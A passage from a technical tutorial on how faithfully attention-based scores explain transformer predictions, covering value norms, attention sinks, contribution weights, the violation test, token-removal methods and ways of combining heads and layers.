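Separators that received more attention tended to have shorter value vectors, so the product of attention and norm stayed small. A heat map of raw attention would show separators and punctuation as prominent in many layers, while a map of attention × value norm would mostly show them as minor. For ordinary words, the attention weight was almost unrelated to the norm.

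The norm also tended to be larger for rarer words. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words by frequency, starting with the most common, and found a correlation of 0.75 between this rank and the norm, but only 0.06 between the rank and the attention weight. When they excluded the special tokens, commas and full stops, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. BERT thus seems to reduce the influence of common words mainly by shortening their vectors, which raw attention cannot show. This is only an average tendency, and a common word such as "not" can still decide whether a review is positive.

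A second experiment tested whether the norm helps to recover word alignments, the pairs of words that correspond in a sentence and its translation. Kobayashi and colleagues trained transformers to translate German into English and matched each English word with the German word that had the highest score. They tried two pairings, because the decoder takes in one English word while it prepares the next. The table shows alignment error rates in per cent, averaged over five training runs, where lower is better:

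| English word to match | Layers | Attention weight | Attention × value norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word about to be produced | average of all | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| the word about to be produced | best | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| the word just taken in | average of all | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| the word just taken in | best | 29.8 | 25.0 |

Two programs built for word alignment, fast_align and GIZA++, scored 28.4 and 21.0 on the same data. The gain over raw attention came mainly from the end-of-sentence token, which received large weights but had short vectors. The gain was larger in a model with eight heads per layer instead of four, where the best error for the word the model had just taken in fell from 38.7 to 26.3.

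Finding the best layer requires reference alignments, which a user may not have. An alternative is to choose the layer with the largest average score. This found the best layer for the word just taken in, with an error of 25.0, but failed for the word about to be produced, with an error of 83.0. Because people made the reference alignments, a low error is better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

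### Attention sinks

The separator in BERT is an example of an attention sink. Sinks are common in transformers because softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head must attend to some token even when it has nothing useful to add for a particular word. If that token has a very short value vector, the head adds almost nothing. Researchers call this a no-op, after the computer instruction that does nothing.

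Newer models show the same pattern, usually at the first token. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) cites the consistently small value vectors of sinks as key evidence for the no-op explanation. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* measured five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models and found that the value norm at the first position was typically 0.05 to 0.30 times the median norm in the same head.

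Some recent models have a learned sink parameter that takes up attention without belonging to any token, but it does not always replace sink tokens. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that the first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which has such a parameter. The paper recommends identifying sinks by a high attention weight combined with a low value norm. This is more reliable than using a list of tokens suspected of being sinks, because punctuation that attracts attention often gathers information from the words before it.

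Multiplying by the norm reduces a sink's score but does not always move it down the ranking. Suppose that in one head a sink has an attention weight of 0.7 and a value vector of length 0.2, while 100 other tokens share the remaining 0.3 equally and have value vectors of length 1. The sink scores 0.14 and each other token scores 0.003. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* found many such heads. In about 51 per cent of heads in Gemma-7B and 60 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B, the first token had the highest attention × value norm more often than any other position.

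Not every sink has a short value vector. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Both kinds look the same on an attention map. One kind had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, as the no-op explanation predicts. The other had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every patch, which they call broadcasting.

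Setting the value vector to zero confirmed the difference. It changed the model's final patch representations very little for no-op sinks but substantially for broadcast sinks. The value norm distinguished the two kinds of sink, but the attention weight could not. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models, where a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions.

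Removing the attention on a no-op sink was much more disruptive than zeroing the sink's value vector. This is probably because the rescaling described above shifts that attention to other patches, so the head adds a contribution that it otherwise would not have made.

### Contribution weights

Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that even a short sink vector is not just an empty space, because its direction matters. Their measure of a token's contribution, which they call its contribution weight, adds the missing angle to attention × value norm. If o is the layer's output, then

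contribution_i = α_i · (‖v_i‖/‖o‖) · cos(v_i, o)

Multiplying the cosine similarity between the weighted value vector α_i v_i and the output o by the relative norm ‖α_i v_i‖/‖o‖ gives α_i v_i·o/‖o‖². This score is positive when α_i v_i points partly along the output and negative when it points partly against it.

They tested the score on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, using maths word problems and educational web pages. For each layer and head, they ranked tokens by their average score over all later positions. They then set the value vectors of a chosen percentage of tokens to zero, taking the highest-ranked tokens in one test and the lowest-ranked in another, and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. A good ranking should produce a large rise in the first test and a small one in the second.

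Raw attention did worst overall. Multiplying by the value norm helped, dividing by the norm of the output helped slightly more, and adding the angle brought the largest improvement. This order changed briefly for DeepSeek-7B when the highest-ranked tokens were removed from web text. When low-ranked tokens were removed during tasks such as general-knowledge questions and reading comprehension with Llama-3.1-8B, contribution weights preserved accuracy up to higher removal rates than the other scores. These tests used the absolute value of the contribution, so the improvement from adding the angle came from the size of the cosine, not its sign.

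These results exclude sinks. Cunningham and Muça Cirone wanted to compare tokens that carry meaning, so they did not remove any token whose vector was almost parallel to the first token's (a cosine above 0.95). When they allowed sinks to be removed, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. They concluded that raw attention wrongly ranks sinks as critical. That conclusion is questionable, because under their measure a steep rise in perplexity counts in a ranking's favour, and a token whose removal ruins the model is critical in some sense. The main tests are better evidence about which content words matter than about whether sinks should rank highly.

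A separate analysis shows how much each factor accounts for. Cunningham and Muça Cirone fitted contribution weights in Llama-3.1-8B to products of one or two of their three factors. The table gives the share of variance explained on web text:

| Factors | All tokens | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| attention weight | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| weight × relative norm | 0.489 | 0.157 | 0.579 |
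| weight × cosine | 0.305 | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| relative norm × cosine | 0.020 | 0.725 | 0.021 |

The last column shows the earlier result that the cosine matters more than the norm among later tokens. When the first token is included, the norm helps more than the cosine, probably because it separates the sink from the other tokens. The attention weight is nearly useless for the first token. The figures for maths problems are similar. The analysis fits a product to its own factors, so it describes how the product varies but is not a further test of whether contribution weights identify important tokens.

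### Short vectors that push back

The angle also changes the explanation of sinks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the value vector of the first token had a cosine of about −0.2 with the vectors of later tokens, while the later tokens' vectors had a cosine of about 0.2 with one another. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* likewise found typical cosines between −0.1 and −0.2 in all five of its models. The sink therefore tends to cancel part of the other tokens' contribution.

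For example, suppose the ordinary tokens have an average value vector of (2, 0) and the sink has a value vector of (−0.5, 0). If the sink's weight is a, the first component of the output is 2(1 − a) − 0.5a = 2 − 2.5a. The output is zero at a = 0.8 but has a length of 0.5 at a = 1. If the sink only took up attention, the output would be shortest when the sink received all of it. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the shortest outputs in Llama-3.1-8B occurred at sink weights well below 1, although the vectors in that model only partly oppose each other and do not cancel completely.

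They then tested whether this matters to predictions. Using 128 texts of 1,024 tokens, they gradually shrank the first token's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30. Perplexity rose steadily as the vectors shrank, which suggests that sink vectors affect predictions even though they are short. In their explanation, many small weights on ordinary tokens add up to a drift in a common direction, which the sink offsets.

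The result conflicts with a pure no-op account for this model, but it doesn't refute the findings of Fesser and colleagues, who zeroed no-op sinks in vision transformers with little effect, because the two groups used different models and measured different outcomes. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) supports the view that direction matters, at least in models that combine text with other kinds of input. Sink vectors in that study were short but structured, and rotating each head's output towards the sink's direction improved performance. It is safest to treat a short sink vector as small rather than zero, particularly when its weight is large.

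### Alignment with the layer and with the prediction

Contribution weights use the angle between a token's vector and the layer's own output, not its angle to the prediction, which is why "waiter" came first by this measure in the restaurant review. A long vector also shifts the output towards its own direction, so a token that dominates the sum tends to have a high cosine with the output.

The angle to the layer's output can be a reasonable compromise in a language model with dozens of layers, since later layers may use the output in many ways and the removal tests suggest that the score reflects their combined use of it fairly well. It is unnecessary in a classifier with one attention layer, because replacing o with the readout gradient in the dot product takes no more work and gives α_i ∇g(c)·v_i, which is attention × gradient.

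### Where the norm misleads

Attention × value norm is never negative, so it cannot distinguish tokens that support a prediction from tokens that count against it. Liu and colleagues give the example of a Yelp review containing both "good service" and "horrible garbage", which the model classified as negative. Attention × value norm marked both phrases as support for that prediction, although "good service" counted against it. Across their non-transformer models, removing the token with the highest attention × value norm moved the output the wrong way in 24 per cent of cases, compared with 31 per cent for raw attention. Because multiplying by the norm cannot change a score's sign, it can have helped only by changing which token ranked first.

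The score can also be high for a token whose value vector is long in a direction that the readout ignores, as with "waiter". The size of this error depends on the units of each component, which are partly arbitrary. Dividing the second component of every value vector in the four-token model by 100 does not change the model's predictions, because the readout gives that component a weight of zero. But the vector of "waiter" becomes (0.5, 0.1), and its score drops from 1.00 to 0.05, which moves it from first place to third. Attention × gradient stays the same. Adding a constant vector to all the value vectors, which distorts attention × gradient, also changes the norms.

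If the readout is linear and produces several logits, the norm can be taken after applying the readout matrix W, which has one row per class. The vector α_i W v_i lists what token i adds to each logit, and its length is a score that leaves out components the readout does not use. Rescaling the components of the value vectors does not change this score if the columns of W are rescaled to compensate. In the example, with one logit, it gives "waiter" 0.05 in both versions of the model. The score still has no sign, but it can show in a single map which tokens affected any of the classes.

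### Check the spread of the norms first

If all value vectors in a text have the same length, attention × value norm ranks the tokens exactly as raw attention does. The norm can reverse the order of two tokens only if the token with the smaller weight has the longer vector, and the ratio of their lengths is greater than the ratio of their weights. In an average BERT head, a vector one standard deviation above the mean length is about 1.6 times (1.22/0.78) as long as one a standard deviation below it, so the norm would rarely reverse the order of two tokens whose weights differ by a factor of three.

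Before interpreting the map, it helps to identify tokens that combine a high attention weight with a very short value vector, since these are probably sinks, and report them separately. The next step is to compute the coefficient of variation of the remaining value norms. When it is small, as it is within the heads of the Llama, Gemma and Mistral models mentioned above, multiplying by the norm mostly reproduces raw attention, including its mistakes. In the restaurant review, the coefficient across all four tokens is 0.99, which is enough to reorder them completely.

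When value norms vary widely, they strongly affect the score, but this doesn't mean the score is right. The next step is to check the angle between each of the longest value vectors and the readout gradient. When that gradient is available, attention × gradient is usually the better score for explaining a prediction. Attention × value norm is more useful when there is no single output to differentiate, as in a study of what one head passes on, or when the software exposes attention weights and value vectors but cannot run a backward pass.

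## Testing the scores by removing tokens

Exact removal takes little compute in a classifier with one attention layer, so anyone with access to the model can test a score before relying on it. Liu and colleagues proposed a simple test of this kind in 2022. They argued that earlier faithfulness tests checked whether a large score marks an influential token but not whether that token supports the prediction or counts against it.

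### The violation test

The violation test has five steps:

1. Run the model on a text and record the predicted class and the model's confidence in it.
2. Compute the scores for that class and find the token x* whose score has the largest absolute value.
3. Remove x* and run the model again.
4. Subtract the new confidence from the old one: ΔC = p(x) − p(x without x*). A positive ΔC means that the token supported the prediction.
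5. Compare the sign of ΔC with the sign of the score. If the signs are opposite, the text counts as a violation.

The violation rate is the share of texts that end in a violation. Raw attention and attention × value norm are never negative, so a violation for them means the model became more confident without the top token.

In the four-token restaurant review, the model predicts "negative review" with a logit of 0.59. The table applies the test to the logit, using the removal effects worked out earlier:

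| Score | Top token | Drop in logit, renormalised removal | Result | Drop in logit, plain removal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| raw attention | full stop | −0.327 | violation | 0.04 | pass |
| attention × value norm | waiter | −0.010 | violation | 0.05 | pass |
| attention × gradient | awful | 1.033 | pass | 0.90 | pass |

All three scores pass under plain removal, but only attention × gradient passes under renormalised removal. A report that describes the method only as "setting the attention weight to zero" therefore leaves out a detail that can reverse the result.

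The test also ignores the size of the effect. "Waiter" fails by 0.010 and the full stop by 0.327, but each counts as one violation. Recording ΔC itself helps make near misses visible.

Using the probability instead of the logit would not change any result here because, with two classes and a single logit, the probability rises whenever the logit does. With more classes, the probability can fall even when the logit rises, because it also depends on the other logits.

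### Violation rates in older models and transformers

Liu and colleagues applied the test to nine explanation methods on nine datasets. The tasks were sentiment analysis, topic classification, paraphrase detection, natural language inference, question answering and visual question answering. They used eight architectures. Four combined an LSTM or CNN encoder with additive or scaled dot-product attention. The other four answered questions about images, and two of these, VisualBERT and LXMERT, were transformers. For image questions, a "token" could be a region of the image.

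The results are averages over the three removal methods: deletion, a mask token and zeroed attention. For the transformers, the three generic scores use only the last attention layer.

| Score | Violation rate, LSTM, CNN and similar models | Violation rate, transformers |
|---|---|---|
| random | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| raw attention | 0.309 | 0.454 |
| attention × value norm | 0.244 | 0.423 |
| input × gradient | 0.121 | 0.501 |
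| integrated gradients | 0.095 | 0.419 |
| attention × gradient | 0.069 | 0.287 |

The random rate is the right baseline. It is below one half, probably because the random scores were positive and removing a token lowers confidence more often than it raises it. In the older models, raw attention had 27 per cent fewer violations than random scores, and attention × gradient had 84 per cent fewer. In the transformers, the reductions were 3 and 39 per cent, so raw attention from the last layer was hardly better than chance at finding a token that supported the prediction.

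The remaining four methods work only in transformers. Their rates ranged from 0.212, for a method that multiplies attention by its gradient in every layer, to 0.461.

The rates behind these averages vary widely between models. Integrated gradients had a rate of 4 per cent on one model that answers questions about images and 23 per cent on a CNN with additive attention. Liu and colleagues tested the transformers only on questions about images, so differences between the two columns could come from the task, the architecture or both.

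### A good sign with a poor ranking

The same study includes four tests of magnitude. The first two are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, introduced earlier. The third, AUC-TP, masks a growing share of the top-ranked tokens, from 0 to 90 per cent, and takes the area under the curve of the model's performance. A low area is good, because performance should fall quickly when the important tokens are masked first. The fourth is the rank correlation between the absolute scores and the measured effects of removing tokens.

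| Model family | Score | AUC-TP (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher) | Sufficiency (lower) | Rank correlation (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, CNN and similar | random | 0.570 | 0.060 | 0.226 | −0.030 |
| | raw attention | 0.422 | 0.248 | 0.105 | 0.411 |
| | attention × value norm | 0.402 | 0.257 | 0.089 | 0.478 |
| | attention × gradient | 0.352 | 0.359 | 0.018 | 0.535 |
| transformers | random | 0.581 | 0.028 | 0.189 | 0.000 |
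| | raw attention | 0.477 | 0.136 | 0.150 | 0.360 |
| | attention × value norm | 0.472 | 0.146 | 0.146 | 0.136 |
| | attention × gradient | 0.538 | 0.127 | 0.145 | 0.131 |

In the older models, attention × gradient is the best of the three scores on every test. In the transformers it has by far the fewest violations, but it does worse than raw attention on AUC-TP, comprehensiveness and rank correlation, and is only slightly better on sufficiency. These results can both hold because the violation test examines one token per input, while AUC-TP masks up to nine tenths of the tokens. A score can have the right direction for its top token and still rank the rest poorly, so the low violation rate in a transformer is no reason to trust the whole heat map.

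Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on the model as well as the explanation, so comparing the two halves of the table can't establish that explanations of transformers are less faithful. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows why. Take two linear models with four inputs, all equal to 1. One model has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other has weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. In both cases the weights are a perfect explanation. Removing the inputs one by one in the correct order and averaging the drops gives a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, only because the second relies on fewer inputs.

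When inputs can replace each other, even the best possible ranking gets a low comprehensiveness. On one dataset, Edin and colleagues found that the highest achievable value averaged 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a comprehensiveness of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. To correct for this, they search for the best and worst orderings on each text and rescale comprehensiveness to the range between them.

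Liu and colleagues also checked whether the older measures would have revealed the violations. They sampled LXMERT inputs with different levels of violation and compared their results on those measures. The distributions were nearly the same whether an explanation showed a violation under all of the removal methods or none. They suggest this is because tokens ranked just below the top one often have the correct sign, so a test that removes many tokens at once hides an error in the top token.

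### Why the gradient helps even without its sign

Multiplying by the gradient changes two things. It can put a different token first, and it can give that token a negative sign. Liu and colleagues separated the two by multiplying attention by the absolute value of the gradient alone, or by its sign alone:

| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News topics | Image questions (VQA 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| raw attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
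| attention × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| attention × absolute gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Multiplying attention by only the sign of the gradient leaves the top token the same as for raw attention, because the absolute scores are still the attention weights. Any improvement comes from giving that token the correct sign. Multiplying attention by the absolute gradient never produces a negative score, so all of the improvement comes from choosing a different token. On Yelp, each change alone removes about half of the violations.

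Attention times the absolute gradient has no sign, but it can do much better than raw attention on a test of signs because it moves tokens with almost no effect down the ranking. Raw attention often selects these tokens, and the direction of ΔC for them is close to random. A token with a large effect is more likely to support the prediction than to oppose it, because the model predicted the class when the evidence for it outweighed the evidence against it.

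In the restaurant review, multiplying attention by only the sign of the gradient leaves the full stop on top with a positive score, and it still fails under renormalised removal. Multiplying by the absolute gradient moves "awful" to the top, and it passes. The value norm also changes the top token but ignores direction, which probably explains its smaller gain.

### Depth

Liu and colleagues suspected that the transformers did worse because they have more layers. To test this, they added non-linear layers to the four LSTM and CNN models and repeated the violation test on Yelp and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The violation rate rose with the number of layers for almost all the methods.

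For attention × gradient, this result fits the earlier analysis of curved readouts, since each added non-linear layer can make the gradient a worse guide to the effect of removing a token completely. That effect cannot explain a rise for scores that use no gradient, and the experiment does not isolate the cause. Still, the result gives users of deeper models a reason to run the test themselves instead of relying on the 0.069 figure.

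### Is the test fair to unsigned scores?

One could object that the test is unfair to raw attention, which was never meant to show whether a token supports or opposes a decision. Liu and colleagues reply that an explanation which can't separate the two easily misleads people about the reasons for the decision. They also state that violations do not make attention-based explanations meaningless.

Both positions are reasonable because they concern different uses of the map. If the caption reads "words that led to this prediction", the violation rate measures how often the caption is wrong about the most prominent word. If it reads "words the model attended to", the violation rate is irrelevant. If the map is meant to show words that influenced the prediction in either direction, a magnitude test is appropriate.

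The objection also applies to magnitude tests that follow the confidence in one class, because gradient-based scores use information about that class while raw attention is the same for every class. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured this effect in a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They removed image patches in order from highest to lowest score and recorded the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. They then made a class-free version of each gradient method by using absolute gradients and averaging its maps over the three classes.

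| Method | For one class | Averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|
| random | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| last-layer attention | (same for all classes) | 0.407 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |

Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention and gradients across layers, was clearly better than attention when it could use the class but no better otherwise, so its advantage seems to come from the class information. Grad-SAM, which weights attention maps by class gradients and is the closest of these methods to attention × gradient, had no advantage over last-layer attention in either form. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' magnitude results for transformers. The evidence comes from a single task with 116 test scans and a model that was right 57 per cent of the time, although a faithful method should describe a weak model as accurately as a strong one.

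### One token is a small sample

The violation test checks only the token with the largest score, although a heat map colours every token. Liu and colleagues use this token to represent the whole explanation because they reason that the largest scores should at least have the correct sign. Passing the test therefore gives no information about the other tokens.

In the four-token example, only "awful" supports the prediction under renormalised removal. Attention × gradient passes the test, yet it has the wrong sign for two of the four tokens, the full stop and "waiter". Raw attention has the wrong sign for three. The centred score, which subtracts the weighted average gradient, has the right sign for all four. In a small classifier, there is little reason to test only the top token. Counting the wrong signs among the top five, or weighting each error by the size of ΔC, is more informative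 and takes almost the same effort.

The number of texts also matters, because a violation rate r is a proportion and its standard error over n texts is √(r(1 − r)/n). With 100 texts and a rate of 0.31, the 95 per cent interval extends about 9 percentage points either way, which is too wide to distinguish raw attention from attention × value norm in the older models. With 1,000 texts, the interval extends about 3 points either way.

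### Removal creates unfamiliar inputs

A text with a word missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an extreme example. Suppose a model learns to classify the sentiment of single words, and a test replaces each word with a mask token that never appeared in training. The test then measures every word's importance against the model's prediction for the mask token, which depends largely on the random starting weights and other training choices. The measured importance therefore depends on them too, although people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

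Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on two datasets with ten random seeds each, removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random, and measured how far accuracy fell. Every method removed the same tokens, so a larger fall suggested that the method itself had produced stranger inputs. Using the mask token and hiding the token from attention in every layer worked best. Deleting tokens outright lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points more than hiding them, and replacing their embeddings with zeros lowered it by up to 10.5 points more than using the mask token.

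For ordinary models, they recommend only the mask token or attention masking. They also accept deletion if the training data included texts with tokens removed. Liu and colleagues cite this work for their three removal methods, but they include deletion without describing any such training. They acknowledge that measuring changes in confidence is a limitation, but say that they used several removal methods and that this kind of noise is unavoidable in current evaluations. Averaging over the methods reduces errors that differ between them, but not errors they share.

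Changing the training is a more thorough solution. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training example with most of its tokens removed. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised it by up to 22.9 points on incomplete texts. When they searched at random for the tokens to remove, the best comprehensiveness they found was up to 24 points lower than in ordinary models. High comprehensiveness in an ordinary model can therefore come partly from the input being unlike the training examples.

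Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea by masking a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in half of each fine-tuning batch. They also checked statistically whether the masked test inputs were still unfamiliar to the model. Both remedies produce a new model, so they are useful only to people who have yet to train the model they want to explain.

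### A bias towards one class

Unfamiliar inputs are a particular problem for a sign test if they consistently push predictions in one direction. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a brain scan classifier that changed its answer from "tumour" to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant areas, although the tumour remained visible.

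Suppose that removing any patch raises the logit for "healthy" by 0.2, regardless of what the patch contains. In a scan that the model calls healthy, a patch may add 0.1 to that logit. Removing it should lower the logit by 0.1, but the bias makes the logit rise by 0.1 instead, so a correct positive score counts as a violation. In a scan that the model calls a tumour, the same bias makes a patch with weak evidence against a tumour look like evidence for one, so an incorrect positive score passes the test. The bias is too small to reverse the sign of large effects.

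Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on complete inputs and on inputs with random parts removed. They correct it without changing the model, by fitting a small linear adjustment to the logits so that predictions on incomplete inputs match those on complete ones. This reduced the bias in image, text and table classifiers, including Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions. The bias varied strongly with the share of the input removed, so they recommend a separate adjustment for each share. The violation test removes a single token, so in long texts the bias probably affects it less than it affects tests that remove half of the input.

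A simpler check, which requires no fitting, is to compute the violation rate of random positive scores separately for each predicted class. If the rate is 20 per cent for scans predicted to be "tumour" and 65 per cent for those predicted to be "healthy", the removal method probably favours "healthy".

### Results change with the removal method

Poolpol and colleagues also repeated their test with different ways of removing patches. When they replaced patches with a value far below the normal range, which looks black, every method got between 0.346 and 0.358, while random scores got 0.355, so by this test none of the explanations was useful. When they removed the same patches from the attention computation, random scores got 0.512 and the gradient-based methods got between 0.336 and 0.447. The black patches probably disturbed the model so much that their location hardly mattered.

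Evaluations of current language models have similar problems. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which tests attributions on six models, cautions that deletion results depend on the removal method, so comparisons need to use the same one. Huang and Chan found that some existing measures favour methods that happen to keep more words.

The sign of a score also depends on the removal method. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit. It replaces the tokens of interest with an end-of-sequence marker, measures the change in the log-probability of a language model's response, and divides that change among the tokens. Positive scores mean support for the response and negative scores mean opposition, but only in comparison with that marker.

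Their method also replaces the gradient with a secant slope, which is the actual change in output divided by the change in input. For the earlier token that contributed 8 to a logit of 6, the gradient of the probability was about 0.0025 per unit of the logit. The secant slope between the logits with and without that token is 0.11, about 45 times as steep. Liang and colleagues use such slopes throughout the network, so the scores add up exactly to the measured change. They evaluate the scores with deletion tests and by checking whether the scores recover annotated evidence. Even when the scores add up correctly, a token's score may not have the same sign as the effect of removing that token alone, so a sign test would still be useful.

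### A protocol for checking a score

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that an attribution is meaningful only relative to choices such as the reference input and the form of removal, and that studies should report these choices. The following procedure makes them explicit and is short enough for readers to run on their own models.

1. **Fix the claim.** Write down the output, the class and whether the scores concern encoder states or words. Use several hundred texts that the model did not see in training.
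2. **Add a random baseline.** For an unsigned score, draw random positive numbers. For a signed score, shuffle the scores among the tokens of each text, which keeps the same mix of positive and negative values. Madsen and colleagues count an explanation as faithful only if masking its top tokens harms performance more than masking random ones.
3. **Use two removal methods and report them separately.** Renormalised removal tests the encoder states, and replacing the word with a mask token tests the word itself. If the model has attention sinks, keep them in place. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks, deteriorated early even when they removed the lowest-ranked tokens, because most scores had ranked some of its sinks low.
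4. **Run a magnitude test.** Compute comprehensiveness at several cut-offs. If the text is repetitive, recompute the scores after each removal, as Madsen and colleagues do, because a token can become important once its duplicate has gone. Compare scores only within the same model.
5. **Run a sign test.** Report the violation rate with its margin of error, the size of ΔC and the rate for each predicted class. For an unsigned score, describe the result as the share of texts in which the top token counted against the prediction.

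If a score beats the random baseline on magnitude but not on sign, it can still show which tokens are influential, as long as they aren't captioned as reasons for the prediction. If it beats the baseline only on sign, the sign of the top token's score is more trustworthy than the order of the remaining tokens. When the two removal methods disagree, the first thing to check is how much the encoder mixes information between words.

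## Using the scores in transformers with many heads and layers

A single additive layer gives each token one weight. In each of BERT-base's 144 heads, every position has its own set of weights over all the tokens, so a text of 100 tokens has 1.44 million weights. Getting one score per token requires choosing a position and combining its weights across heads and layers.

### Which row to use

In a transformer, every position has its own query. Let A be one head's attention matrix, where A_ij is the weight on token j for the query at position i. Each row of A then corresponds to the weights α_1, …, α_n in an additive layer.

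The natural row to use is the one for the position whose final state produces the prediction. In BERT classifiers and many vision transformers, this is the classification token, an extra token at the start. In a model that generates text, it is the last position so far, because the state there predicts the next token. Each generated token therefore needs its own row. For example, the row for explaining the fifth token is the one at the fourth token's position.

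In the last layer, the gradient selects the relevant row automatically. Only one final state reaches the output, so the gradient with respect to every other row is exactly zero. Raw attention doesn't zero out the other rows. Summing all the rows is particularly misleading in a language model that only looks backwards, because the first token receives attention from every position and the last token only from itself.

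Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, compared the two options on BERT classifiers, combining all layers and heads in both cases. The table shows comprehensiveness, where higher is better:

| Score | Rows | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| raw attention | all | 0.072 | 0.046 | 0.030 |
| raw attention | classification token | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
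| attention × gradient, negatives set to zero | all | 0.152 | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| attention × gradient, negatives set to zero | classification token | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |

The paper presents the classification-token scores as Shapley values, which divide a total fairly among players in a game, but notes that here they are just rescaled entries of the row. The gradient-based version did about as well as SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by masking many sets of tokens, and it needs only one forward and one backward pass.

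Using a single row also helped the gradient-based score. This is slightly surprising, because in earlier layers the other rows affect the prediction indirectly, and their gradients include that effect. Setting negatives to zero may partly explain the improvement, because it stops the many small entries in those rows from cancelling.

### Combining heads

Raw attention scores are usually the mean or the maximum across heads. If one head gives a token a weight of 0.9 and 11 other heads give it 0.02, its mean is 0.093, which is lower than that of a token with 0.10 in every head. The maximum would rank the first token higher, even if the rest of the model did not use that head's output. A token that is an attention sink in just one head can therefore rank first by maximum.

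Neither option accounts for what the heads add to the output. Suppose a token has a weight of 0.5 in each of two heads. After the output projection, its value vectors are (2, 0) in one head and (−2, 0) in the other, and the readout is w = (1, 0).

| Way of combining the heads | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| mean attention | (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 | 0.5 |
| sum of the norms | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 | 2 |
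| norm of the summed vectors | length of (1, 0) + (−1, 0) | 0 |
| sum of attention × gradient | 1 − 1 | 0 |
| mean of attention × gradient, negatives set to zero first | (1 + 0) / 2 | 0.5 |

Setting the token's weight to zero in both heads leaves the output unchanged, so its overall score should be zero. The sum of the norms is the most misleading score here because it adds the sizes of two contributions that cancel.

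To compute attention × value norm across heads, one should project each head's value vector, multiply it by its attention weight, add the resulting vectors and then take the length of the sum. The projection has to come before the addition because the heads' vectors have no common coordinates until they are projected.

The gradient products can simply be added. If f_h(x_j) is token j's projected value vector in head h, α_hj its weight there, and u the gradient of y with respect to the attention layer's output, then

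Σ_h α_hj · ∂y/∂α_hj = u · Σ_h α_hj f_h(x_j)

This is the single-head identity with the summed vector in place of α_i v_i. The norm of the summed vector again limits how large the total can be.

Each head's attention weight should be multiplied by its gradient before averaging across heads. If two heads have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and gradients of 2 and −2, the products are 1.8 and −0.2, with a mean of 0.8. Averaging the weights and gradients separately and then multiplying gives 0.5 × 0 = 0.

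Many methods set negative products to zero before averaging the heads, which can make opposing evidence look like support. For example, a token with products of 0.2 and −1.0 in two heads lowers the output by 0.8 overall, but its score after clipping is 0.1, so a heat map would show it as weak support. Adding the heads first and clipping afterwards would give zero. For a sign test, it is better not to clip.

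### Combining layers

The simplest option is to use only the last layer's scores. But each state there has passed through all the earlier layers and may contain information from many tokens, so the last layer's weights are a poor guide to the importance of individual words. The high violation rates for transformers in the previous section came from last-layer scores.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, instead track how information moves through all the layers. For each layer, they multiply attention by its gradient in every head, set negatives to zero and average over heads. They call the resulting matrix Ā. Then they update a relevance matrix R, from the first layer to the last:

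R ← R + Ā·R

R starts as the identity matrix, since each token at first contains only itself. The first R on the right represents the residual connection, which carries each state past the attention layer unchanged. The product Ā·R adds what each position receives from the others, including what they received in earlier layers. After the last layer, the classification token's row of R gives the scores.

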